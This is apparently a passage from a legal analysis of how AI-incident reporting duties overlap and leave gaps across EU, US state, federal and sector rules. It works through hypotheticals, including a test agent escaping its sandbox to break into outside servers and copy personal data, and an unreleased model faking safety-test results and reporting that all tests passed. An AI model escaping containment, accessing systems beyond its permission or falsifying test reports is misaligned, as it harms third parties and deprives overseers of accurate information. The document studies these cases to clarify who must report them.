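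CIRCIA exempts intrusions carried out in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, which covers ordinary security testing. The exemption would not apply to the payroll agent, because the developer, not the payroll company, asked for the hacking exercise.

Companies can already report to CISA voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure. In November, CISA revised its form to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A developer whose own agent had damaged its systems might reasonably be unsure whether to select hacking techniques or insider threat.

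China's deadlines are much shorter. Under measures in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The measures cover software faults as well as attacks, so an AI agent's mistake could have to be reported if it did enough damage. They apply only to networks and services inside China, so they matter mostly to Chinese developers.

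### Public companies and their investors

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make this determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, which limits its ability to postpone disclosure by putting off the decision. The disclosure describes the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but the company may leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

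The US attorney general can delay the disclosure by up to 30 days, and can extend the delay, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A foreign government's theft of model weights would be an obvious candidate for a delay. The delay applies only to this filing, so the company would still have to meet the deadlines for confidential reports to other authorities.

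The SEC's definition covers unauthorised events on, or conducted through, a company's information systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. The payroll agent acted through the developer's systems but endangered somebody else's. An investor's lawyer could argue that the payroll server counts as the developer's system because the definition includes systems a company "uses" and the agent was using the server, but that reading is probably too strained. The escape from the test network fits the definition better because it happened on the developer's own systems, but few investors would care about one login unless a lawsuit or a government order followed.

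Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are already public, and each earns so much from other businesses that it could plausibly call a fairly serious AI incident immaterial. A company whose main asset is its models would find that harder to argue.

Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026. The four-day disclosure duty does not apply to private companies, and would start for Anthropic once its SEC registration took effect. The prospectus, however, must already be free of misleading statements about material risks, so a developer whose agents have broken into other companies cannot safely describe such break-ins as something that might happen. In 2021, the publisher Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that, among other things, it had presented a data breach as a hypothetical risk after hackers had already taken students' records.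 A listing can therefore lead a developer to disclose incidents that no AI law requires it to report, though in a general account of the company's risks and possibly long after the event.

### Thieves copy a model's weights

The theft of a frontier model's weights from the developer's own servers is close to what legislators had in mind when they wrote cybersecurity laws. A 2024 EU regulation defines which incidents are significant under NIS2 for cloud providers and similar companies, and it includes the theft of trade secrets. Weights that a developer keeps secret should qualify as trade secrets. A developer that counts as a cloud provider would therefore have to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the theft, compared with five days under the AI Act's Code of Practice.

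The GDPR might apply as well. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract that data from it. If somebody could extract personal data from the stolen weights, the theft might be a personal data breach. But to report it as a personal data breach, the developer would have to admit that its model contains personal data, which it may be denying in other proceedings.

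As of December 2026, a private developer that has only its model weights stolen may not have to tell any American authority, unless a contract requires it to. CIRCIA would probably cover the theft as a substantial loss of confidentiality, but its duties have not started. State breach laws apply only when personal information is involved, the SEC's rule applies only to public companies, and California's SB 53 covers the theft only if it results in death or injury. Most developers would presumably call the FBI anyway, partly because they would want help.

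### An agent enters another company's network

In the payroll login example, by contrast, the company that has to consider reporting is the one that doesn't know what happened. Events of this kind have already occurred. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Merken and Scarcella mention Anthropic's disclosure that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

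Suppose that the payroll company sells its software as a cloud service in both Europe and the United States, that CIRCIA's duties are in force and cover the company, and that the login is serious enough to report. Because the company noticed nothing on 2 March, its reporting deadlines depend on when the developer calls.

| Report | Due if the developer calls at noon on 24 March, when its engineer finds the login | Due if it calls at noon on 9 April, when its lawyers have finished |
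|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, from the payroll company | 25 March | 10 April |
| NIS2 notification, from the payroll company | 27 March | 12 April |
| GDPR notice, from employers, if the payroll company tells them at once | 27 March | 12 April |
| CIRCIA report, from the payroll company | 27 March | 12 April |
| NIS2 final report, from the payroll company | 27 April | 12 May |

Every report in the right-hand column is on time, but no cybersecurity or privacy authority learns of the login for at least 38 days. The deadlines may never start if the developer never calls.

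The login may not be serious enough to require any of these reports. But the payroll company cannot tell from its own records whether the login came from a test agent or from a criminal who now has everyone's bank details, so it may have to assume it was a criminal. The developer's transcript contains much of the information the company needs to decide whether to report and then to fill in the forms.

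| What the victim's reports may have to cover | What the developer can add |
|---|---|
| How long the intruder had access | The times of the agent's first and last actions |
| Which information it reached | Which files it listed or opened, and whether their contents are now in the developer's records |
| How it got in | That it used a default password, and what else it tried |
| Who was responsible | That the intruder was a developer's agent, and whom to contact |
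| Whether the danger is over | Whether the agent changed anything or left any accounts or files behind |

CISA proposed requiring nearly all of this under CIRCIA, including the contact details of anyone the victim reasonably believes is responsible. The victim has to supply only the information that is available, so it can meet its deadline without the developer's help. Its first report might then attribute the login to an unknown criminal. If the developer calls later, the victim must promptly send CISA an update.

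No general rule seems to require the developer to notify the payroll company, with which it has no relationship. Under these laws, duties to inform other companies mostly depend on a commercial relationship. A processor must tell its controller, a NIS2 company must tell the recipients of its services, and a manufacturer must tell the users of its product. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability to whoever maintains the affected component, but only if the component is part of the manufacturer's own product.

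Other laws almost cover this case. If the developer keeps personal data from the payroll server in its transcripts, it may become a controller of those copies, and the GDPR could then require it to inform the employees concerned, though not the payroll company, within a month. The developer is exempt if contacting the employees would take disproportionate effort. In many US states, a company that maintains personal information for somebody else must tell the owner about a breach, but legislators wrote that rule for service providers that have suffered a breach, not for the intruder. American courts also sometimes hold that someone who has created a continuing danger of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, which can include warning people. That duty might help the clinic whose server crashed, but it would hardly help a company whose files an agent has listed.

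That leaves the voluntary guide from NIST, NSA and CISA, which advises coordinating with affected parties. The guide also recommends that developers collect and retain evidence of an incident, which would at least preserve the answers until the victim asked for them. A victim that knows whom to sue can eventually get the transcript through a court, but most of its reporting deadlines would have passed by then.

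The maker of any software that the agent exploits can be in a similar position. If the agent had escaped through an unknown flaw in a commercial gateway, the gateway's manufacturer would want to fix the flaw for its other customers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to report an actively exploited vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the vulnerability. The manufacturer would not have this evidence unless the developer shared it, and a regulator might not consider an agent doing a hacking exercise malicious.

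### A model deceives its developer

An engineer asks an unreleased model to rerun a set of safety tests. The model runs none of them, makes up plausible results and reports that every test passed. The engineer finds out three days later. Nobody has accessed anything without permission, and no file is missing, altered or exposed.

Safety researchers would probably find this deception more alarming than the payroll login, but none of the rules in this area clearly covers it. The GDPR and the state breach laws apply only to personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act only to products on the market. This case involves neither. NIS2, CIRCIA and the SEC's rule apply only when data or systems are harmed. Even a public company that considered the deception material would therefore not face the SEC's four-day deadline, though it might have to discuss the problem in a later periodic report or before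 selling shares.

If false test results counted as compromising the integrity of the developer's information, every wrong answer a chatbot gives would also be a cybersecurity incident, and authorities would receive far more reports than they could read. The general US definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of security policy, so it could cover falsified tests without covering every wrong answer if the developer's policy forbids models from falsifying tests. But CIRCIA's definition leaves out policy violations.

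If the model had edited its activity log instead, it would have altered real data, and the integrity argument would be much stronger. The developer or an authority would still have to show that the effect was significant under NIS2 or substantial under CIRCIA. A changed log that disrupts no service and causes no financial loss would probably meet neither test, even if it hid something dangerous. California's rule on deception fits both versions better, provided that the model's behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

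## What do sector regulators require when a frontier model is part of a product?

Hospitals and banks often use frontier models inside products that other companies have built. The product maker accesses the developer's model over the internet, adds its own software, instructions and data, and sells the result under its own name. Sector rules usually put the duty to report on the company that makes or uses the finished product, so the developer may have no duty to report to the sector's regulator even when its model is the part that failed.

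European and American law both define a medical device by its intended medical use. An ordinary chatbot usually doesn't meet that definition, so if a doctor asks it for a dose and gets a dangerous answer, nobody has to file a device report.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 (EU) | The device's manufacturer | An incident that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious decline in health or a serious public health threat | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a public health threat | The device authority of the country where it happened |
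| Medical device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 (US) | Manufacturers and importers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that probably would if it happened again | For manufacturers, 30 days from awareness, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident affecting the firm's computer systems | 4 hours from classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; fuller reports follow | The firm's financial supervisor |
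| Standing General Order on crashes (US) | Companies on which the road safety regulator has served the order | A crash on a public road with driving automation engaged in the previous 30 seconds, and a listed outcome | 5 days from notice, or monthly for lesser crashes | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) |

### Medical devices

Medical device rules cover near misses, unlike the AI Act. If a pharmacist catches a tool's dangerous recommendation before the patient takes the drug, the manufacturer may have to report it in both Europe and the United States. An EU manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it.

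US medical device rules do not treat a component supplier as a manufacturer unless the component is itself a finished device, which a general-purpose model is not. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, if the clinicians can check the basis of the advice themselves.

### Financial firms

DORA has applied since January 2025 and replaces NIS2's reporting duty for the firms it covers. An incident that affects a critical service is major if it passes two of several thresholds, such as 100,000 affected customers or two hours of downtime, or if it involves malicious access that could lead to a loss of data.

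Suppose a bank screens payments with a tool built on a frontier model, and the model goes down for three hours, delaying payments for 200,000 customers. The bank notices at 9 a.m. and classifies the incident as major at 2 p.m., so its first notice is due by 6 p.m. If it had waited until 8 a.m. the next day to classify the incident, it would have had one hour to send the notice.

An outage fits DORA's reporting trigger well, but a model that runs normally while turning down creditworthy loan applicants does not, because nothing has compromised the security of the bank's systems.

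DORA also regulates the contract between the bank and its supplier. The supplier must agree to help when an incident involves its service. If the service supports an important function, the supplier must also tell the bank about developments that could materially affect the service. Banks keep a register of these contracts for their supervisors, who could use it to find other banks that depend on the same supplier. But if the bank bought the tool from a product maker, the developer is a subcontractor, and the register covers subcontractors less fully.

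### Road vehicles

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently requires companies to report a crash within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, companies must also report within five days if any vehicle needs towing, and must report many lesser crashes monthly.

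The reporting period starts when the company receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The order also covers prototypes, so it avoids the argument about unreleased models that complicates the AI Act. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

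The order treats software as vehicle equipment, so NHTSA can serve the order on suppliers as well as carmakers. The companies it names include the chipmaker Nvidia and comma.ai, which makes driver assistance software. NHTSA could add a frontier developer whose model helped to steer a car, but the developer would have no duty under the order until NHTSA served it. A model that only answers the driver's spoken questions is not driving automation, so if it distracts a driver who is steering by hand, the resulting crash falls outside the order.

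In its May notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order in its current form and declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' burden. The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, had objected that the 2025 version dropped some reporting requirements and did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

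### When the AI Act requires a second report

Article 73 of the AI Act narrows its reporting duty where a sector already has one. Under paragraph 10, if a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, to an authority that the member state chooses. The provider reports injuries and deaths only under the medical device rules.

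Paragraph 9 does the same for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, if the provider is subject to an equivalent reporting duty in another EU law. The European Commission's draft guidance gives examples of what such a provider would still have to report:

- An electricity system cuts power to poor neighbourhoods first, because it uses a stand-in for household income.
- A maintenance system delays repairs to water pipes in areas where an ethnic minority lives.
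- A lending model uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods.
- An insurer's tool infers genetic risks from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums.

The draft has no example for medical devices, only an empty pair of brackets.

Under the Act's wording, the exemption in paragraph 9 depends on whether the provider itself is subject to another law with equivalent reporting duties. A software company that sells a scoring tool to 40 banks is usually not a financial firm under DORA, so the exemption would not cover it. Law firms have summarised the exemption more broadly, as covering whole sectors. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) applies it to AI systems in financial services, and Taylor Wessing (2025) applies it to systems in any sector with equivalent duties.

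The difference matters most for infrastructure. Suppose a software company supplies an AI system that controls pressure in a gas network, and a wrong setting causes an explosion that kills a worker but doesn't interrupt the gas supply. Under the AI Act's wording, the software company must report the death unless it has an equivalent duty of its own. Under the draft guidance, however, the Act requires reports only of rights violations for infrastructure systems. EU cybersecurity and critical infrastructure laws might not require the gas company to report the death either, because its duties under them depend mainly on disruption to its service. A workplace safety inspector would surely hear about the explosion but might never learn that an AI system had set the pressure.

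The European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), changed which products Article 73 covers without amending the article itself. The draft guidance lists machinery among the products whose makers may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and their sector's law. The omnibus has since moved machinery to the group exempt from Article 73, which includes cars and aircraft. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Toys and lifts remain subject to both duties. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Parliament wanted to move every product law the same way, which would have ended even the rights reports for medical devices.

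The omnibus also redirects some reports from national authorities to the AI Office. If a frontier developer builds a high-risk hiring tool on its own model, it will report serious incidents with the tool to the AI Office. Medical devices are an exception, so a developer that makes its own hospital tool will still report to national authorities.

### A faulty update in two countries

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer updates a model that another company uses in its dosing assistant for hospitals. Germany and the United States both regulate the assistant as a medical device. The product maker tests the update but doesn't notice that the assistant now sometimes fails to account for poor kidney function when it recommends a blood thinner. On 4 March a patient in Germany bleeds and needs emergency surgery. On 6 March a pharmacist in Ohio catches the same mistake in time. The product maker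 learns of the German patient on 5 March and the Ohio error on 8 March, and switches the assistant back to the previous version of the model.

| Who might learn of the fault | How | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| German device authority | The product maker reports the injury | 15 March |
| FDA | The product maker reports the German injury, because it also sells the device in the United States | 4 April |
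| FDA | The product maker reports the Ohio malfunction | 7 April |
| Other hospitals that use the assistant | The product maker tells them about the correction | No fixed date, but without delay in the EU |
| The model's developer | The product maker chooses to tell it, or a contract requires it to | None in law |
| AI Office | The developer reports under Article 55 | 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, if it has signed the Code of Practice |
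| Makers of other products built on the model | The developer or the product maker chooses to tell them | None |

The reporting duties in the first four rows work fairly well. The German authority learns of the injury within 11 days, and hospitals that use the same assistant get a warning. California and New York would probably receive no report, because a wrong dose is not a loss of control over the model.

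Whether anyone else finds out depends on the product maker contacting the developer. It has good reason to, since it can't repair a model it doesn't own and may want compensation. But it has already stopped the harm by changing one setting, and its lawyers may prefer not to put their theory of the fault in writing. If the product maker says nothing, the developer has nothing to report and the AI Office may never hear of the update.

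If the product maker does call, for example on 12 March, the developer may struggle to confirm the problem. Health companies often buy access on terms under which the developer keeps no record of the model's inputs and outputs. The evidence is then in the product maker's files, mixed with patient data that the product maker can't freely share. The developer might also conclude that the product maker's instructions caused the error and that it therefore has no serious incident to report. If the developer accepts that its model was involved, its report to the AI Office is due on 27 March.

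The AI Act's rules on sharing information along the supply chain mostly cover what developers must tell product makers. Developers must document their models' abilities and limits for the companies that build on them. Once the high-risk rules apply, a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give, and the European Union has added fines for failing to do so. The main exception is the Code of Practice, under which signatories should tell product makers and users how to report incidents to them, but the Code can't oblige a product maker to use that channel.

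Device quality standards help at an earlier stage. Where applicable, they call for a written agreement that a supplier will announce changes before making them. That gave the product maker in this example a chance to test the update, but it does not give the developer the test result.

### Does the exemption scatter the evidence?

Article 73's exemptions remove some duplicate reporting. Without paragraph 10, the German injury would eventually require two reports with nearly the same deadline. One criticism is that the exemptions also scatter the evidence about one model among many regulators. Taylor Wessing's conclusion that the arrangement ensures legal certainty is too optimistic, because the Commission has not yet explained how Article 73 fits with privacy and cybersecurity law.

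The exemption can also divide the reporting of a single fault between two laws. From August 2028, if the dosing assistant made more dangerous errors for patients of one ethnic group across many hospitals, the product maker would report the injuries under device law and the discrimination under the AI Act. A member state may send those reports to different offices, although the same records explain both.

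The criticism overstates the harm done by the exemption, however. By default, the existing device authority supervises AI in medical devices under the AI Act, and the financial supervisor does so for banks. Many of the missing reports would therefore have gone to an office that already receives the sector report. The more serious loss occurs when national authorities pass AI Act reports on to the Commission. An injury reported only under device law may not reach the Commission that way, and the Commission is where someone could notice that a hospital tool in Germany and a scoring tool in Spain had failed after the same update.

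The crash order shows that a regulator can cut duplicate reports and still keep an overall view of crashes. Since 2025, only one of the companies involved in a crash has had to report it, unless another has materially different information, and all reports still go to NHTSA. The agency estimates that companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on this reporting, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

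Defenders of sector reporting reply that a sector regulator understands the harm better, and for injuries they are probably right. A device authority can judge whether a dose was dangerous, compare the case with ordinary complications and order a correction. The AI Office's small staff would have to learn to do this. According to the NHTSA notice, crash reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations, which also supports the defenders' argument. A sector regulator can also pursue a software supplier directly. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai after its software was linked to five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

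A frontier model can be in a dosing assistant, a loan tool and a car at once, so its incidents can fall to several regulators, whereas crashes involving comma.ai's driving software all fall to one. Sector reports often don't identify the model. The FDA's standard form records the device's brand and manufacturer, so the model's name appears only if somebody writes it in the description. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report but lets companies request confidentiality for the driving software's version and the crash description.

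The German device authority can make the product maker withdraw the faulty update from its dosing assistant, but it has no power over an insurer's chatbot that still runs on the same update. The AI Office can demand access to the model itself, though it would first need a reason to investigate.

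## Where do the duties duplicate, contradict or miss each other?

When companies complain that reporting rules conflict, they can mean duplication or contradiction. Duplication means reporting the same facts several times, which takes staff time. A contradiction exists when obeying one rule makes it hard or unlawful to obey another, which can put a company in breach whatever it does. A gap is an event that no rule covers. Gaps don't burden developers, so developers have little reason to complain about them, even though outsiders lose the most from them.

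California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's act both call their duties "cumulative" with duties under other laws, so a report to one state does not satisfy the other. This duplication adds little work because both states ask for the same four items and a developer can send them the same text. The EU's AI Act removes some double reporting for high-risk systems, but Article 55, which covers frontier models, has no such exemption. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, says that reports under the AI Act do not replace breach notices under the GDPR.

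Some duplication is useful. A data protection authority can order a company to warn the people whose data it lost, and the AI Office can demand access to the model, but neither can do both.

### The main rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
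| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Likely causal link; the outer limit runs from awareness by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority, which tells the Commission | As for Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies, but not the public |
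| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | AI office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Any governmental entity, but not the public |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Officials owe secrecy, but the company must warn people at high risk |
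| NIS2 | Significant incident affecting the company's services | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | National cybersecurity team or authority | The authority may inform the public after consulting the company |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | Cybersecurity teams in other countries where the product is on sale |
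| SEC rule | Material cybersecurity incident at a public company | Finding of materiality | Four business days | The public | Everyone |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | CISA | Other federal agencies, but not the public |

Illinois will add 72-hour reports to two offices. Such 72-hour deadlines are common, but different events can start them. New York's period can start when a developer reasonably believes that its model injured someone. The GDPR's period starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, which EU data protection authorities take to mean that it is reasonably certain an incident has compromised personal data. One event can therefore start these two periods on different days, or start only one of them.

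### One incident with dates

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a California developer tests the hacking skills of an unreleased model on rented servers in Canada. The model escapes the test network and enters a server belonging to a company in Hamburg. It copies a file with the names and bank details of 2,000 people into its working notes, which the developer stores. The model does not hurt anyone or hide anything.

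On 20 March the developer's staff come across the strangers' records in the agent's transcript. On 22 March they trace the file to Hamburg and work out that a misconfigured gateway let the agent out. They phone the Hamburg company the same day and learn that it had noticed nothing. The developer has signed the Code of Practice and sells older models in Europe.

The table reflects the law as of December 2026. Deadlines are in calendar days, except the SEC's, and don't account for weekend or holiday extensions.

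| Report | From | To | Due | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach notice | Hamburg company | Hamburg's data protection authority | 25 March | Almost certainly |
| NIS2 early warning, notification and final report | Hamburg company | Germany's federal cybersecurity office | 23 March, 25 March and 25 April | Only if the company is of a listed type and the incident is significant |
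| Article 55 initial report, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer | AI Office | 25 March, or 27 March if awareness began on 22 March | Doubtful |
| Article 55 initial report, as an infringement of fundamental rights only | Developer | AI Office | 4 April, or 6 April | Doubtful |
| GDPR breach notice | Developer | A data protection authority | 23 March, or 25 March | Probably not |
| GDPR information about the copied data | Developer | The 2,000 people | 1 April | Doubtful |
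| New York report | Developer | State AI office | 23 March, or 25 March | No, because the agent injured and deceived nobody |
| California report | Developer | Cal OES | 4 April, or 6 April | No, for the same reason |
| SEC disclosure | Developer | The public | 26 March, if it finds the incident material on 22 March | Only if the developer is a public company, and probably not then |

The Article 73 duty does not apply because the agent is not a high-risk system and the duty does not start until December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to a model that is not on the market.

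The Hamburg company's GDPR notice is the only report that is close to certain. The company could argue that nobody is at risk because the developer has promised to delete the file. EU guidance takes into account whether the recipient is trustworthy, but a developer whose agent has just broken in is unlikely to qualify.

The duty to report to the AI Office again depends on whether the Act covers an unreleased model. It also depends on whether the incident caused a reportable harm. Copying personal data without permission plausibly infringes an EU law that protects fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft interpretation requires large-scale interference with those rights, and it is hard to say whether affecting 2,000 people is enough.

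The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches doesn't mention scale, but that may not settle the question. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the terms they define, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day limit only sets a deadline for breaches that have already led to one of the Act's harms. That weakens the view that signatories agreed to report serious breaches in their own right. However, the category expressly includes copying of model weights, which may harm nobody for months, so it was probably meant to do more than shorten the deadline for harmful breaches.

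A cautious signatory would report by 25 March, because the Code's limits also apply when a signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach. Staff who find a stranger's file in their agent's transcript surely suspect that on 20 March. If the signatory reports on 25 March and the incident is still unresolved, its next update is due by 22 April.

The developer's own duties under the GDPR are less clear. The security breach happened at the Hamburg company, so the developer probably doesn't have to send its own breach notice. However, it holds the copied data, and its one-month deadline to inform the people concerned would run from 1 March, so 19 days would have passed before anyone there knew about the file. But the GDPR covers a company with no European establishment only when it uses data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU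 or monitoring their behaviour, and an accidental copy fits neither. If the developer has a European office, lawyers could argue about whether the test was connected with that office's activities.

So this incident produces little duplication. The Hamburg company reports to one or two authorities and the developer to one at most. Only a more serious incident would require the many reports that developers worry about. If the model had already been on sale everywhere, and the agent had crashed a hospital's server and injured a patient, the developer would probably have had to report to the AI Office, Cal OES, New York's AI office and two offices in Illinois. The hospital would have reported to two German authorities. If the developer learned everything on 22 March, its reports would be due on 25 March in New York and Illinois, 27 March at the AI Office and 6 April in California. Duplication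 therefore arises mainly in serious incidents, when the engineers who know the facts are busiest. The gaps are mainly in incidents that hurt nobody.

### Can obeying one rule break another?

Most apparent contradictions disappear on a close reading, but two can be real. The US can restrict the export of technical information that the EU requires, and a federal contract can forbid a report that New York requires.

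**Preserving evidence and containing the agent.** Article 73(6), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, bars the provider of a high-risk system from investigating in ways that could disturb the evidence until it has informed the authorities, but the provider doesn't have to wait for their permission. In one afternoon, a provider can cut the agent's network access, copy the system in its current state, send a short notice and then install a patch.

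A harder case is an agent that is still doing damage and will lose its working memory when someone switches it off. The ban covers investigation, and switching the agent off is containment, so the provider can do it at once and should record what the shutdown erased. Article 55 has no such ban, so the Hamburg developer doesn't face this problem.

The developer's main difficulty with evidence comes from privacy law. The Hamburg company wants the developer to delete the bank details, while investigators need the transcript that contains them. The GDPR lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims or to meet an obligation under EU law. The developer can therefore restrict access to the original transcript, blank out the bank details in the copies its engineers use and delete the rest. The Code also calls for signatories to redact their reports where other EU law requires it.

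**Public disclosure and official secrecy.** The SEC's rule is the main one that requires publication. The attorney general can delay a disclosure, and SEC rules let companies leave out classified information. German law excuses a company from warning individuals about a data breach if the warning would reveal information it must legally keep secret. Article 2 of the AI Act (ETO AGORA's copy) leaves national security to member states. If the agent had entered a German intelligence service's server, the German government could object to the AI Office receiving the details.

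Reports to the American states are confidential and need only a short statement, which can usually omit classified details. If the incident's existence is itself classified, federal secrecy law overrides the state reporting duty. However, New York's act, unlike SB 53, does not give way to a conflicting federal contract. If a defence contract forbids a developer to mention an incident to anyone, the developer may have to choose between breaching the contract and missing New York's 72-hour deadline. It could argue that the federal interest prevails, but only after the deadline had passed. A contract clause permitting disclosures required by law would protect the developer better.

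**Foreign regulators and export controls.** Most of what a developer reports at first is not controlled technology. The dates of the incident, the harm and a plain account of events would rarely need an export licence. US controls on hacking tools also exempt technical information that companies exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. That exemption fits a call to the Hamburg company or Germany's cybersecurity office, which have repairs to make, better than a report to the AI Office, which supervises developers and does not repair systems.

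The conflict arises over the final report, which includes a root cause analysis. The US Commerce Department could decide that sending some of this material requires a licence, and then refuse one. The Code allows redactions only to comply with EU law, so US law would not justify them. The developer would then break US law by sending the full report and fail to meet the Code by sending a redacted one.

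Careful drafting can't remove this conflict, but reporting in stages postpones it. The final report is due 60 days after the developer resolves the incident, which may be long enough to get a licence or for the two governments to agree on what the AI Office can see. If no licence is required and an American official merely asks the developer not to tell the AI Office, the developer breaks no law by telling it anyway, though it may face other consequences.

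**Provisional reports and later liability.** A developer that reports within three days will get some facts wrong, and may worry that a correction will look like an admission that the first report was false. However, Article 73 expressly permits an incomplete initial report (Taylor Wessing, 2025), and the Code and both states also let developers add facts later. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

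In her memo on signing the first version of the RAISE Act, New York Governor Hochul said that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its own knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The text that takes effect in January, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), does not include this statement, but it doesn't stop a developer from describing those limits.

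This is mostly a drafting problem. A report that says "We have checked four of eleven logs and found no copying so far" stays true if someone later finds a copied file, while one that says "The agent copied no data" does not. The firm also advises companies to keep their account consistent for federal regulators while they meet New York's deadline, which is easier if every report draws on one dated chronology.

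A developer can tell the AI Office that an event was a serious incident and tell California that it was not a critical safety incident without contradicting itself, because the definitions differ. It would have more trouble telling the AI Office that the copying seriously interfered with people's rights while telling a data protection authority that nobody was at risk. Even a carefully worded report can help somebody who sues the developer, but this drawback of reporting doesn't mean that the duties contradict each other.

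### Where did the incident happen, and who leads?

Under Article 73, reports go to the member states where the incident "occurred", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. If the Hamburg agent were a high-risk system, the incident could have occurred in Canada, where the agent ran, California, where staff misconfigured the gateway, or Germany, where the server stood. Germany is the most natural answer, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. But if half of the 2,000 people live in Austria, the harm arguably occurred there too.

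Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the deployer's business location determines the relevant member state if nobody knows where an incident occurred. This rule works for a hospital in Lyon that uses someone else's tool, but it identifies no member state when a developer deploys its own agent from California.

Article 55 avoids most of this by naming the AI Office as the recipient of reports, wherever the incident happens. Whether the Act applies still depends on geography, because its duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based.

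SB 53 has no clause on territory, and its definition of an incident doesn't say where a person must be hurt, so an injury in Hamburg presumably counts if a Californian developer's model caused it. A developer in London with no business in California could reasonably doubt that the state can demand a report from it. New York requires some link between the model and the state. Davis Wright Tremaine outlines a broader objection from opponents of such laws, which is that New York, by setting its own standards, in effect dictates how a developer manages its model worldwide and so burdens interstate commerce. The US Supreme Court made that kind of argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork from other states. The firm also expects the federal government to argue that mandatory disclosures are compelled speech. If a court accepted either argument against the reporting duty,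 there would be a gap in New York where duties now overlap.

No single authority takes the lead under all these laws. In the Hamburg case, the AI Office would deal with the model, Germany's cybersecurity office with the break-in, and Hamburg's data protection authority with the company that lost the data. If the developer's main European office is in Dublin, the Irish data protection authority would normally lead any inquiry into whether the developer handled the copied file lawfully. Each of these authorities can ask for the same transcript.

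The rules are clearer for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office supervises most of these, and a national authority that suspects a violation can ask it to assess the matter under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The AI Office must also send copies of its information requests to the authority of the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. But it may use what it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. This protects the developer from having its answers used in a privacy case, but the privacy authority may have to ask its own questions, which creates some duplication.

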